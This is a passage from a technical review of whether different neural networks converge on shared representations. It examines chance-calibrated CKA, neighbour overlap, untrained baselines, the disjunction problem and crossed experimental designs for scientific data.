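Shared design could produce agreement without any shared data. The most direct evidence comes from *Convergence Without Understanding*, in which Muhammad Usama and Dong Eui Chang gave 800 problems about mathematics, science, common misconceptions and everyday events to 14 language models from 8 families. They recorded each model's activity at the last token before it began its answer, and compared all 91 pairs of models. When they repeated this with untrained networks, whose weights were still random, the networks were more alike than the trained models. Cárdenas Piepereit made a similar comparison for one pair of models, Qwen2 and FLAN-T5, and also found that the untrained networks were more alike when measured by CKA, but not by neighbour overlap.

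| Comparison | Measure | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 language models (Usama and Chang) | CKA | 0.864 | 0.612 |
| 14 language models (Usama and Chang) | Neighbour overlap | 0.592 | 0.435 |
| Qwen2 and FLAN-T5 (Cárdenas Piepereit) | CKA | 0.81–0.82 | 0.013–0.015 |
| Qwen2 and FLAN-T5 (Cárdenas Piepereit) | Neighbour overlap | 0.05–0.06 | 0.18–0.30 |

Usama and Chang conclude that these models start out similar because they are all transformers, and that training makes them less similar. They therefore attribute the remaining similarity to shared design and data. The mechanism is probably that an untrained transformer gives nearly equal weight to every earlier word, so its final activity is a rough average over the words of the problem. Any two such networks will place problems with similar wording close together. Usama and Chang found a milder version of this after training.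 The models spread their attention more widely on problems that few of them could solve, and were also more alike on those problems, with a CKA of 0.897 against 0.830 on problems that most of them solved. In mathematics, however, they were more alike on the easy problems.

The usual reply is that network size inflates raw CKA. Gröger and colleagues show that the score expected by chance grows with the number of entries in each embedding relative to the number of inputs. For the simplest kind of random embedding, with d entries and n inputs, the expected score is about d/(d + n). Embeddings of 4,096 entries are common in models of this size. By this formula, two unrelated networks with embeddings that wide would have a CKA of about 0.84 on 800 inputs, close to the 0.864 in the table. Trained networks of the same width can still score lower. Cárdenas Piepereit attributes the reversal on CKA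 to a few very large entries that dominate the embeddings of trained models, so far fewer than 4,096 entries effectively count.

This reply works for CKA but not for neighbour overlap, whose chance level doesn't depend on width. With five neighbours and 800 problems, chance is 5/799, or about 0.006, but the untrained networks reached 0.592, so they did place many of the same problems near each other. Calibrating against shuffled pairings would remove little of this overlap, because shuffling estimates the overlap between unrelated networks, not between untrained ones.

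The result does not seem to be general, however. Shang and colleagues, who compare the displacements between inputs instead of their positions, found almost no similarity between untrained networks. *The Platonic Defense* (2026) reports that encoders trained without labels scored 30 to 100 times higher than untrained ones. Even within Usama and Chang's data, similarity between trained models differed sharply across layers. CKA was 0.875 in the layers before a probe could tell whether the model would answer correctly, and 0.274 in the layers after, so training probably separates models mainly in the layers where they prepare their answers.

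Equal scores can also reflect different kinds of agreement. In Cárdenas Piepereit's tests, related words clustered at some or all layers in the trained versions of Qwen2 and FLAN-T5, but in none of 20 tests on the untrained versions. A high raw score between two trained language models is therefore poor evidence that they learned something in common, though they may have.

### Families of design

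If shared design drives convergence, trained models should most resemble other models with similar architectures. Cárdenas Piepereit found this pattern using CKA. Three models from different companies that read text only from left to right scored 0.16 to 0.42 with one another in their middle layers, but at most 0.11 with FLAN-T5, which reads in both directions. Neighbour overlap did not separate the two groups. FLAN-T5 was also trained on a different task, so the CKA result can't be attributed to architecture alone.

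A shared training procedure could also drive convergence, since Ziyin and Chuang prove that the noise in ordinary training can select matching solutions. But sharing a procedure doesn't guarantee agreement. Nielsen and colleagues repeatedly trained the same design on the same small photographs, with a two-dimensional embedding. The categories "truck" and "automobile" were neighbours every time, while some of the others changed places. Data, design and task were the same in every run, so they can't explain why one part of the arrangement was stable and another was not. The stable pairing may instead reflect the resemblance between trucks and cars themselves.

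### Inputs that make models look alike

People also choose the inputs on which they compare networks, and a broad enough selection can make almost any two look similar. Suppose that a test set contains 500 recipes and 500 football reports, and that the only similarity between two models is that both separate the recipes from the reports. About half of all pairs of texts contain one of each kind, and both models place the texts in these mixed pairs further apart than those in same-kind pairs. Even if the models' rankings are unrelated within the mixed pairs and within the same-kind pairs, the rank correlation between their two sets of distances is 0.75.

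*Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (Wu and Khosla, 2026) reports signs of this in 16 language models. The rank correlation was about 0.53 over a broad sample of web text, but about 0.10 for only the pairs of texts that lay very close together. The breadth of the sample can't fully explain the higher figure, because the correlation stayed near 0.5 within groups of sentences that had the same meaning or called for the same response.

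They also altered the sentences given to one of the two models to test what the agreement depends on. Changing "The president advised the doctor" to "The doctor advised the president" barely lowered the score, although it reverses who advised whom. Adding or removing a negation cut the score from 0.43 to 0.18, and scrambling the word order cut it from 0.47 to 0.22. The models therefore share some sensitivity to structure, but much of their agreement comes from the words alone. When both models received lists of invented words, the correlation was still 0.31, compared with about 0.48 for sentences with a single invented word. Lists of invented words describe nothing in the world, so the remaining agreement must come from how models process strings of letters.

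### What changes when people did not write the data

Nobody decided which atoms should sit next to each other in a molecule in the way that writers choose words, so human choices can't explain convergence on data from nature as they could explain why language models arrange weekdays in a circle. Two networks may still converge because they learn from the same database, use the same architecture and optimiser, or predict the same quantity, and the test set may make them look alike. Materials models can group by dataset, and proteins can resemble one another because of common descent. Shared design may matter even more in science, where engineers often build known physical laws into a network, such as the rule that rotating a molecule leaves its energy unchanged. Two networks with that rule built in will both follow it without having learned it from the data.

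### The disjunction problem

Even if researchers could rule out every shared source, a philosophical objection would remain. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue that similarity between networks can't show what the networks represent. They draw on the disjunction problem, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised about minds. Suppose a brain state occurs whenever someone sees a dog, and also when that person sees a horse in poor light. If the state represents whatever causes it, then it represents "dog, or horse in poor light", and the person has made no mistake about the horse. The state also varies with the pattern of light that the dog reflects, so it could equally represent that pattern. CKA and neighbour overlap only measure how a network's responses to different inputs relate to one another, so they can't distinguish a representation of a thing from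 a representation of something that regularly accompanies it.

Many philosophers answer Fodor by appealing to function. They say a state represents dogs if its function is to help the animal deal with dogs. Some derive that function from evolution, which would exclude neural networks. Landau and Keren favour Nicholas Shea's version, in which learning from success and failure can also give a state its function. To find out what a network represents, researchers would then have to study how its later layers use the activity of earlier ones.

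Temperature illustrates how far the objection goes. In a sealed, rigid container, the pressure of a gas rises in proportion to its temperature, so two networks could have identical arrangements while one tracks temperature and the other tracks pressure. No similarity score on those containers would reveal the difference. The agreement would still be due to the world, because both quantities are properties of the gas, but it would not show that the networks' shared abstraction is temperature. A researcher can check this by testing containers of different volumes, in which gases at the same temperature can have different pressures.

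The disjunction problem is more serious when people introduced the property that varies with the intended one. Suppose a researcher simulated hot gases with shorter time steps than cold ones. Two networks trained on these simulations might then agree because both track the time step, which reflects the researcher's habits. In such cases the problem is a version of the common-source confound, and using non-human data does not remove it.

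The objection therefore weakens the inference to world-driven abstractions but does not defeat it. Landau and Keren mainly target the stronger claim that networks are converging on reality itself, and they accept that the evidence is compatible with the more modest reading that models develop similar useful structures. A world-driven abstraction requires more than usefulness, because its structure has to come from the system under study, but it does not require settling what each network's activity is about. Landau and Keren also link Fodor's problem to Gröger and colleagues' finding about chance similarity, though the two are separate. Calibration removes accidental agreement, but the companion in Fodor's problem is real, so no amount of shuffling would remove it.

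Studying function is sound advice, because two networks can contain the same information but use it differently. Cárdenas Piepereit learned a translation from one model's activity to another's and inserted the translated activity while the second model was writing. In all three pairs of models tested, the translation identified the right question out of 20 in 45% to 50% of cases. But inserting the translated activity steered the output towards that question in only one pair, in 23% of trials.

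### Predictions for non-human data

If shared sources and design drive convergence, networks trained on molecules or galaxies should group by training set, architecture or task rather than by performance. Two excellent networks with different data and designs should have less similar representations than an excellent and a mediocre network that share both. The world-driven view predicts the reverse once networks are good enough. Grouping by architecture would not by itself show which view is right, because some architectures may capture more of the world than others, and research teams tend to pair certain architectures with certain data. Training every architecture on every dataset would separate the effects of architecture and data.

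Agreement should also fall when researchers make the training sets disjoint, and fall again when they vary the design. Some drop is compatible with either view, since Li and colleagues' networks became less alike as their training sets overlapped less, even though both sets came from the same collection. The views differ on how much agreement should remain. If shared sources are the whole explanation, networks with separate data, designs and tasks should agree no more than untrained networks of the same designs do on the same inputs. Agreement that is well above that level and grows with performance would be hard to explain without some role for the world itself.

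Another check, modelled on the lists of invented words, is to use meaningless inputs. A researcher could give shuffled sequences to protein models, or randomly placed atoms to interatomic potentials. If two networks agree as closely on these inputs as on real proteins and materials, their agreement probably comes from how they process any input.

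## The view that models agree only on nearest neighbours

Large networks can get a high CKA by chance because they are wide, and their depth also raises scores. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects. After the correction, agreement grew much less on measures of the whole layout, while neighbour overlap grew as before. They therefore proposed the Aristotelian hypothesis. Researchers have since questioned whether the global agreement really disappears, and whether the remaining agreement is as local as neighbour overlap suggests.

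### How size raises a score

If two networks' embeddings are unrelated random numbers centred on zero, their chance CKA of about d/(d + n) comes from the diagonals of the two tables of inner products. An entry on a table's diagonal is the inner product of an input with itself, a sum of d squares, so it comes to about d for embeddings with d entries. Any other entry is a sum of d products, some positive and some negative, which mostly cancel and leave a number around √d in size. Both tables therefore have a heavy diagonal, and CKA counts the two diagonals as agreement. For n inputs, leaving centring aside, the expected score is about

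$$\frac{nd^2}{nd^2+n^2d}=\frac{d}{d+n}$$

The n matching diagonal entries add nd² to both the numerator and the denominator, while the roughly n² other entries add n²d to the denominator only. With 1,024 inputs, unrelated embeddings score 0.5 if they have 1,024 dimensions and 0.89 if they have 8,192.

Trained networks are less extreme, because a few directions usually carry most of the variation in their embeddings. Shi and colleagues give a more general rule, in which the chance score depends on each network's effective number of dimensions, D:

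$$\text{chance CKA}=\frac{\sqrt{D_A D_B}}{n-1},\qquad D=\frac{(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

The λs are the variances of the embeddings along their main directions. If both networks have an effective dimension of 100, the chance score on 1,024 inputs is about 0.1, even if the embeddings have thousands of entries.

Wider embeddings also inflate the scores of networks that do have something in common. Gröger and colleagues prove that if two networks share a signal that would give a CKA of 0.25 on unlimited inputs, their score on a fixed set of inputs rises towards 1 as the embeddings get wider.

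Depth also raises scores, but for a different reason. Researchers rarely know in advance which layers to compare, so they often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best score. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers, and two 48-layer networks have 2,304. If chance scores varied around 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.01, the best of 144 independent scores would be about 0.126 and the best of 2,304 about 0.135. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real effect is smaller, but it still grows with depth. Larger networks tend to be both wider and deeper, so their raw scores rise for both reasons.

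### Shuffling the pairs

To find out what two networks would score by chance, Gröger and colleagues leave both sets of embeddings as they are and shuffle which input goes with which. The picture of a dog might now go with the caption of a bridge. Any similarity that remains comes from the widths, the number of inputs and the search over layers. They repeat this 200 to 500 times, pool the shuffled scores with the real one, and choose a threshold τ that at most 5% of the pool exceeds. The calibrated score is

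$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{s_{\max}-\tau},\,0\right)$$

Here s is the real score and s_max is the highest possible score, which is 1 for CKA and neighbour overlap. Suppose two small networks have a CKA of 0.60 and a threshold of 0.50. Their calibrated score is 0.10/0.50 = 0.20. Two larger networks have a CKA of 0.85 and a threshold of 0.82, so their calibrated score is 0.03/0.18, or about 0.17. The larger networks appear much more alike than the small ones on the raw scores, but slightly less alike on the calibrated scores.

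When the reported score is the highest over all pairs of layers, each shuffle has to apply to every layer at once, and the best pair has to be found again after each shuffle. Gröger and colleagues found that calibrating each pair separately and then taking the maximum still gave deeper random networks higher scores.

The method assumes that the inputs are interchangeable, which scientific data often are not. If a test set contains ten snapshots from each of a hundred simulations, an ordinary shuffle separates snapshots from the same simulation, and the threshold can be too low. In such cases, Gröger and colleagues advise shuffling within groups or shuffling whole groups.

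### What survived the correction

Gröger and colleagues compared 12 language models with 17 vision networks (204 pairs) on the 1,024 Wikipedia pictures and captions that Huh and colleagues had used. For each similarity measure, they calculated the correlation between its scores and the language models' ranking by ability.

| Measure | Correlation before calibration | Correlation after calibration |
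|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a built-in correction for bias | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The Procrustes measure, calculated for only 48 of the pairs, rotates one set of embeddings onto the other as closely as possible and measures the gap that remains. The growth in similarity with ability largely disappeared from the global measures, but all 204 pairs still scored above chance on both CKA and neighbour overlap. Videos and their descriptions gave a similar pattern, although smaller video networks showed little growth even in neighbour overlap.

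To test whether networks also agree on how far away the neighbours are, Gröger and colleagues used a version of CKA that replaces the inner product of embeddings x and y with

$$\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x-y\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

This quantity is close to zero for any two inputs much further apart than σ. At σ = 0.1, the raw scores were close to 1, but the calibrated scores were close to 0, and most pairs of models did no better than chance. The test may have been too strict to be informative. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports that in length-1 embeddings from the vision network DINOv2, the nearest neighbour among 1,024 pictures has an average cosine similarity of 0.80. This corresponds to a distance of about 0.63, for which the formula gives about two billionths. If Gröger and colleagues' embeddings were on the same scale, nearly every entry off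 the diagonal was effectively zero, so the test could compare very few distances.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) used a test with adjustable strictness. It weighted each shared neighbour from 0 to 1 by how closely the two networks agreed on its distance after rescaling. At a middle setting, where a 10% mismatch cuts the weight to 0.39, the average calibrated score was 39% of the unweighted score. At a setting ten times more tolerant, it was 86% of the unweighted score. Both figures are roughly what one would expect if the distances typically differed by 10% to 20%. That is closer agreement than the earlier test suggested, although even unrelated networks might agree this closely if neighbours all lie at similar distances. The score's growth with the networks' ability weakened as the test became stricter, which supports Gröger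 and colleagues' claim that networks converge on neighbours more than on distances.

### Does the global agreement really disappear?

You et al. object that CKA differs from neighbour overlap in two ways at once, because it is global and it depends on exact distances. They therefore built a global measure that ignores exact distances. For each network, they found the minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the inputs, and counted the links that two networks' trees shared. The calibrated overlap between trees rose with ability, much as neighbour overlap did, and the two measures had a rank correlation of 0.968 across the 204 pairs.

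Shi and colleagues explain why the match is so close. A minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. In their tests, such links made up about 88% of the links that two trees shared, so the new measure mostly repeats neighbour overlap with k = 1. The remaining links, which join one cluster of neighbours to another, matched more often than expected by chance in nearly all pairs, but the tests did not establish that this agreement grows with model size.

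Shi and colleagues have a different reason for doubting that global convergence disappears. Some layers have a much higher effective dimension than others, and therefore a higher chance CKA. When researchers take the best score over all layers, the threshold follows the layers with the highest chance score, which need not be the layers where the networks agree most. If the effective dimension of those layers grows fast enough, calibration can erase a real increase. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, calibration changed the rank correlation between model size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. In the Pythia family, where the raw score grew faster than the threshold, the correlation only fell from 0.93 to 0.89. When Shi and colleagues compared only the middle layers or only the last ones, calibration never reversed the direction of the trend in any of the four families they tested. The LLaMA-1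 figures are weak evidence on their own because they rest on three model sizes, but the threshold behaved as predicted in all four families.

Neighbour overlap is also sensitive to how the embeddings are preprocessed. In the BLOOMZ family, Shi and colleagues found that its correlation with model size at the middle layers was 0.84 when they clipped extreme values before rescaling the embeddings, as Huh and colleagues had done, but −0.92 when they rescaled without clipping. Omitting the clipping also changed the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.70 to −1.00.

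They also tested Gröger and colleagues' explanation that the networks' distances have the same order but different scales. If so, a single rising curve should convert one network's distances into the other's. A straight line accounted for part of the relationship, but allowing any rising curve explained only a further 0.04% to 0.12% of the mismatch. Vision and language networks therefore differ in where they place the inputs, not just in scale.

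### More inputs make the neighbours closer

The overlap expected by chance, k/(n − 1) for k neighbours and n inputs, shrinks as n grows. With k = 10, it is about 1% for a thousand inputs and 0.001% for a million. The overlap measured between models also falls. Koepke and colleagues compared DINOv2 with the language model OpenLLaMA and found an overlap of 13.5% on 1,024 pictures and captions, but only 0.8% when they searched for neighbours among 15 million. With k = 1, the overlap fell from 5.8% to 0.1%.

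Relative to chance, agreement rose, from about 14 times the chance level to about 12,000 times for k = 10. Koepke and colleagues consider this irrelevant, because two identical representations would agree completely at any sample size. On their account, a small collection hides disagreements because it contains few alternatives. If it has only one other car, then for both networks that car may be the nearest neighbour of a picture of a car. With millions of pictures, the nearest neighbour may be a car in the same pose for the vision network and a caption about the same make for the language model, so the two disagree even though both neighbours are reasonable.

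The fall in overlap between pictures and text is not an inevitable result of a larger collection. Two sizes of OpenLLaMA agreed on the single nearest neighbour for 59% to 62% of inputs as the collection grew from a thousand inputs to a million. No pair of models that processed the same kind of data lost more than half of its overlap. Those pairs share much of their training data or design, so their stability is weak evidence about the world, but it shows that high overlap is possible in a large collection. Captions of about 500 words raised the overlap between pictures and text but did not stop its decline.

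Agreement stayed stable when Koepke and colleagues increased k with the size of the collection, so that it always covered the nearest 1% of inputs. That is about the same share as 10 neighbours out of 1,024, but in a collection of a million it is 10,000 inputs, which few people would call a local neighbourhood. They therefore argue that Gröger and colleagues measured agreement on broad categories. In the collection of a million, agreement grew with language ability at k = 10,000 but not at k = 10. Even on the original 1,024 inputs, recent language models that do better on reasoning tests agree less with DINOv2 than the earlier trend would predict.

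Gröger and colleagues seem to find local but not global agreement, while Koepke and colleagues seem to find the opposite. The two results are compatible because what counts as local depends on the number of inputs. Shi and colleagues confirmed this by increasing the number of inputs from 256 to 16,384 in a different collection of photographs. Each doubling cut the overlap in the 10 nearest neighbours (k = 10) by about a third between vision and language networks, by 14% between two vision networks, and by less than 1% between copies of one language model trained from different random seeds. Chance overlap halves with each doubling. Scores from different studies are therefore comparable only if k is a similar fraction of the number of inputs, n.

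### A measure that works in one direction

Neighbour overlap gives the same score whichever network comes first, so it can't reveal that one network contains everything the other does and more. Information imbalance can. Glielmo, Zeni and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking the information content of distance measures*, define it by taking each input's nearest neighbour in A and looking up its rank in B, where rank 1 is the nearest input, rank 2 the next, and so on:

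$$\Delta(A\to B)\approx\frac{2}{N}\,\left\langle r^B \mid r^A=1\right\rangle$$

N is the number of inputs, and the angle brackets denote the average rank. If A and B are unrelated, the average rank is about N/2 and the imbalance is 1. If A's nearest neighbours are also B's, the imbalance is close to 0.

In a simple example, 1,000 towns are scattered at random over a square region. Model A stores each town's latitude and longitude, and model B stores only its latitude. A town's nearest neighbour in A is on average about its 20th nearest in B, so Δ(A → B) is about 0.04. The nearest town in latitude may be at the other end of the region, and on average it is about the 280th nearest in A, so Δ(B → A) is about 0.56. A therefore predicts B's arrangement well, but not the reverse. If both values are low, the models hold much the same information, and if both are middling, each holds something the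 other lacks.

*A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations* (2025) makes the same point with artificial data, where CKA and neighbour overlap detected a loss of agreement but not its direction. Direction matters for scientific models because one may receive a molecule's full three-dimensional structure and another only its chemical formula. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025) compares such models using information imbalance. This measure has a chance value of 1 regardless of the number of inputs, and a neighbour that just misses the top ten still contributes to the score. But it uses only ranks, so like neighbour overlap it can't show whether two models agree on distances.

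### The same arrangement in different coordinates

Two networks could agree on every distance and still have different coordinates. Suppose model A represents each gas sample by two numbers, (x, y), and model B represents the same sample by (−y, x), which is a 90-degree rotation. A researcher fits a predictor on model A and finds that the temperature in kelvins is 100 times the first number.

| Sample | True temperature | Position in A | Position in B | Prediction from A | Prediction from B |
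|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 100 | 0 |
| 2 | 200 | (2, 1) | (−1, 2) | 200 | −100 |
| 3 | 300 | (3, 0) | (0, 3) | 300 | 0 |
| 4 | 400 | (4, 2) | (−2, 4) | 400 | −200 |

The rotation leaves all distances unchanged, so every sample keeps its neighbours, and neighbour overlap and CKA both equal 1. But the predictor gives impossible temperatures on model B. Multiplying model B's second number by 100 still gives the correct temperature. The researcher could fit a linear probe on model B, which would find this relationship, or work out the rotation and keep the original predictor.

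If two networks agree only on neighbours, no rotation will make the predictor exact, because the spacing between samples also differs. A simpler predictor, which estimates a sample's temperature by averaging the known temperatures of its nearest neighbours, can still work in both networks. It gives the same answer wherever the neighbours are the same. It needs no common coordinates, but the samples with known temperatures have to pass through both networks.

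Models that agree globally, on every distance, must also agree locally, on nearest neighbours, but they can agree locally without agreeing globally. Gröger and colleagues therefore say that their hypothesis refines the Platonic one rather than refutes it.

### Predictions for non-human data

On this view, networks trained on molecules, proteins or simulations should share more neighbours than shuffled pairs do, and the excess should grow as the networks improve. Calibrated CKA should grow much less, and a predictor fitted on one network should fail on another unless someone refits it or converts between the two networks' representations. Researchers have tested the view on telescope images. Interatomic potentials show almost the opposite pattern, with high global but low local agreement. Based on Koepke and colleagues' results, overlap at fixed k should also fall as the collection grows,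 and fastest between networks that receive different kinds of measurement.

Early evidence from mass spectrometry suggests that models trained on natural data do not automatically agree on nearest neighbours. A tandem mass spectrometer breaks a molecule into fragments and records their masses. In *Separability Is Not Alignability*, Teh, Koyama and Dubrawski (2026) compared networks trained on such spectra with MoLFormer, a network trained on molecular structures. They shared only 0.03 to 0.09 of their nearest neighbours, whereas different networks for molecular structures shared 0.11 to 0.29. The network that was best at grouping each molecule's spectra had the lowest overlap. Teh and colleagues prove that its kind of training objective can leave the arrangement of different molecules undetermined, because moving a molecule's cluster of spectra need not change the training error as long as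 the clusters stay separate. Two such networks could therefore identify every molecule perfectly and still differ on which molecules are alike. Spectra also do not match structures one to one, since one molecule produces many spectra and some different molecules produce nearly identical ones.

If networks agree only on nearest neighbours, that would count against Huh and colleagues' contrastive argument, but not against the wider claim that the world drives networks to converge on the same abstractions.

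Two models can share an abstraction even if their neighbour overlap collapses in large collections. Suppose both track the temperature of gas samples, and each also records some detail that the other misses. Among a hundred samples, temperature largely determines which ones are close together. Among a million, thousands have almost the same temperature as any given sample, so the details determine which is nearest, and the models choose different neighbours even though both still track temperature. More generally, Shi and colleagues conjecture that, as inputs are added, overlap at fixed k approaches 0 if one model separates inputs that the other places arbitrarily close together, and approaches 1 if the models differ only by local changes of scale.

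This reply relies on agreement about broad differences, but shared human categories or an overly varied test set could also produce that agreement. To rule out these explanations, researchers would have to identify the variable that the shared neighbours have in common.

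## How to design a test with human influence removed

People shape every dataset to some degree, so a good test limits how much of the similarity between two networks' representations human choices can explain. Researchers need to know which choices affect both networks and whether those choices could make both represent their inputs in the same way.

### Where people enter

People can influence a test of convergence at eight levels. They may write the content, label it, choose what to collect, build the recording instrument, choose how to encode the data for the network and, for calculated or simulated data, write the equations. They also design the network and its training objective, and they choose the inputs and the measure for the comparison. The last two levels involve people whatever data is used, so the table covers only the first six. A dash means that people normally have little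 influence at that level.

| Data | Content | Labels | Selection | Instrument | Encoding | Equations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Writers' words | – | Pages kept | – | Alphabet, word pieces | – |
| Photographs | Framing, man-made objects | Often captions or categories | Pictures kept | Camera | Pixels | – |
| Protein databases | – | – | Species sequenced | Sequencing machine | Letters for amino acids | – |
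| Quantum-chemistry datasets | – | Energies and forces | Structures calculated | – | Strings or coordinates | Approximation to quantum mechanics |
| Sky surveys | – | Sometimes catalogue values | Regions and objects | Telescope, filters | Calibrated images | – |
| Random grammars | – | – | Size of the grammar | – | Arbitrary symbols | Form of the rules |
| Physics simulators | – | – | Starting conditions | – | Numbers or rendered pictures | Laws, time step |

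Although evolution produced the proteins, people chose which species to sequence. *The structural history of Eukarya* draws on 1,243 proteomes (full sets of an organism's proteins) from the group that includes animals and fungi, but only 176 from green plants, and attributes the imbalance to a preference for species related to our own. UniProt, the database behind many protein models, also removes sequences it considers redundant. *UniProt data pruning and the growing invisibility of the dark proteome* reports that this removes over 60% of bacterial sequences but under 40% of those from organisms whose cells have nuclei. *Protein language models are biased by unequal sequence sampling across the tree* reports that the models rate proteins from some species as more probable regardless of the protein, largely because the databases represent species unequally.

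In quantum chemistry, people choose the approximation. Most datasets use density functional theory, which estimates a structure's energy from the density of its electrons and comes in many versions. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* lists four versions used in the training sets of its interatomic potentials. Energies from different versions have different starting points, so the researchers had to subtract the part of each energy that depends only on which atoms are present before comparing the models' errors.

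Telescope images also pass through many stages. *Shared Geometry Is Not Shared Physics* (Duraphe, Kannappan and colleagues, 2026) traces a galaxy's light through the atmosphere, the optics, the detector, the calibration and sometimes a further model that produces the catalogue. Each stage loses information, and what is lost differs between surveys.

A human choice can explain agreement between two networks only if it affects both of them and affects some inputs differently from others. A detector that adds the same constant to every image can't explain why both networks place the same galaxies close together, but one that records faint galaxies with more noise can. Networks trained on images from different telescopes are less likely to share that flaw.

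### Three comparisons that papers run together

Many studies compare models by giving them the same inputs. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026), for example, compared 162 vision models on 22,248 photographs of objects. Such studies can show that models agree, but the agreement may come from shared training data. The inputs can also create agreement, since any two networks that preserve some of the similarity between raw inputs will look somewhat alike.

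Other studies give one model two kinds of measurement. Duraphe and colleagues passed images of the same galaxies from two telescopes through the same network and compared how it arranged the galaxies in each case. Agreement means that the network represents something about the galaxies that doesn't depend on the telescope. But the same weights produced both arrangements, so the comparison can't show that two separately trained models would find the same structure.

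Only a comparison between models trained on different data can fully test whether the world drives convergence. In *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*, Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained two networks from separate random starts, each on a different artificial language. The languages had different symbols and low-level rules but the same high-level rules, and the researchers compared the networks on sentences translated between them. The networks had no examples or weights in common, so shared examples or weights could not explain the neighbours they shared. They had the same architecture, which a complete test would also vary.

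### How much a result can change the odds

The choice of which models to compare matters because their agreement helps decide between two hypotheses only if it is more probable under one than the other. Let W be the hypothesis that the world produces the agreement, and S the hypothesis that a shared source or design does. Suppose, for illustration, that two language models trained on the same web pages would agree with probability 0.9 under either hypothesis. Their agreement then multiplies the odds of W against S by 0.9/0.9 = 1, which leaves the odds unchanged.

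Now suppose two networks with different architectures learn from separately collected galaxy images, and would agree with probability 0.8 under W and 0.3 under S. Agreement would multiply the odds of W by 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7, so someone who started at even odds would give W a probability of 73%. Disagreement would multiply the odds by 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29, and lower the probability to 22%. The galaxy test is more informative because agreement is much less likely under S, even though it is also slightly less likely under W.

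A second, independent success with the same probabilities would raise the 73% to 88%. But if both experiments used the same two architectures, the second would add less evidence, because a shared feature of those architectures could explain both results. Controls make a test more informative by reducing the probability of agreement under S, which is 0.3 in this example.

### The crossed design

In the simplest design that separates the explanations, researchers train two architectures on each of two disjoint datasets from the same system. The four networks form six pairs, of which two share only their data, two share only their architecture and two share neither. The researchers then compare all the pairs on inputs that none of the networks has seen.

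Each combination needs several training runs, because networks that perform equally well can still differ internally. In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026), small networks for recognizing handwritten digits reached matching accuracy but kept internal differences from their earlier training through 50,000 updates. Without repeated runs, researchers could mistake such differences for an effect of the data or the architecture.

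The study of nearly sixty scientific models comes closest to the crossed design. It includes two architectures, eSEN and EquiformerV2, each trained on two collections of materials, MPTraj and OMat24. Networks with the same training data agreed more than networks with the same architecture on familiar materials, but architecture mattered more on unfamiliar molecules. The two collections also use different versions of density functional theory, so the effect of the data reflects differences in both the materials and how people calculated their energies.

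Making two datasets disjoint requires removing near-duplicates as well as exact copies. *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (2023) split a collection of face photographs in two, removed images whose cosine similarity to one in the other half exceeded 0.95, and trained a diffusion model on each half. Diffusion models generate images by gradually removing noise. When trained on 100,000 photographs each, the two models turned the same starting noise into nearly identical faces. *Diffusion models under low-noise regime* (2025) replicated the main result but found that the models diverged when the images contained little noise, so they agreed more on the broad structure of faces than on fine detail.

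Close evolutionary relatives are the protein equivalent of near-copies, so each protein family should go entirely to one side of the split. Snapshots from one simulation should stay together for the same reason. Even after a careful split, both halves share the same human selection, as they did for the faces. Using datasets collected by different teams or telescopes would reduce that problem, but the datasets might then cover different kinds of galaxy, which alone could make the networks disagree. The test is therefore worth running both on a split dataset and on separately collected ones.

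### Untrained networks and shuffled pairings

Each trained network needs an untrained counterpart with the same architecture. Without it, researchers can't separate the effects of architecture from those of learning. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) makes this argument for comparisons between networks and brain scans. In that study, an untrained network matched activity in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, better than a trained one did on images 224 pixels wide, but not at the 32 pixels used in training. *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1 depends on a normalisation* (2026) found that, in a second set of scans, the untrained network never matched V1 better under the standard normalisation of the brain data. Researchers should therefore test both networks on inputs like those used in training, and choose the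 preprocessing before they see any scores.

Shuffling how inputs are paired between two models estimates the score that unrelated arrangements of embeddings would get. It doesn't correct for similarity between the raw inputs, because shuffling also breaks the match that this similarity creates between the models. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, show how much input similarity can raise the score. They added so much random noise to the weights of two image networks that the networks were effectively random, then compared their first layers on 20 photographs. The CKA was 0.99, higher than the 0.95 between a trained network and a version of it retrained on similar pictures. The scores were high because photographs with similar pixels had similar embeddings in every network.

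To correct for this, Cui and colleagues build a table K⁰ of the similarities between the raw inputs and subtract the part of each network's table K that K⁰ predicts:

$$K'=K-\alpha K^0$$

The correction uses the number α that makes the remainder K′ as small as possible. After the correction, the random pair scored 0.43 and the trained pair 0.72. The method works best in early layers. In the fourth of eight blocks of layers, corrected CKA distinguished all 50 pairs of trained networks from random ones, while ordinary CKA distinguished at most 28%. From the fifth block on, neither version distinguished more than a few. The correction can also remove too much, because raw inputs contain real structure. If hot gases look different from cold ones in the raw data, subtracting the input similarity removes some of the similarity that comes from both networks representing temperature, so it is worth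 reporting both the corrected and ordinary scores.

Untrained networks sometimes score low. Mahner and colleagues broke each model's arrangement of the inputs into 50 dimensions and measured how consistently each dimension reappeared in other models. Trained models scored up to 0.54, while untrained networks, raw pixels and random noise scored close to zero. They used each network's second-to-last layer, where raw similarity between inputs probably matters less than in the first layer.

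### Data with the same statistics but no underlying system

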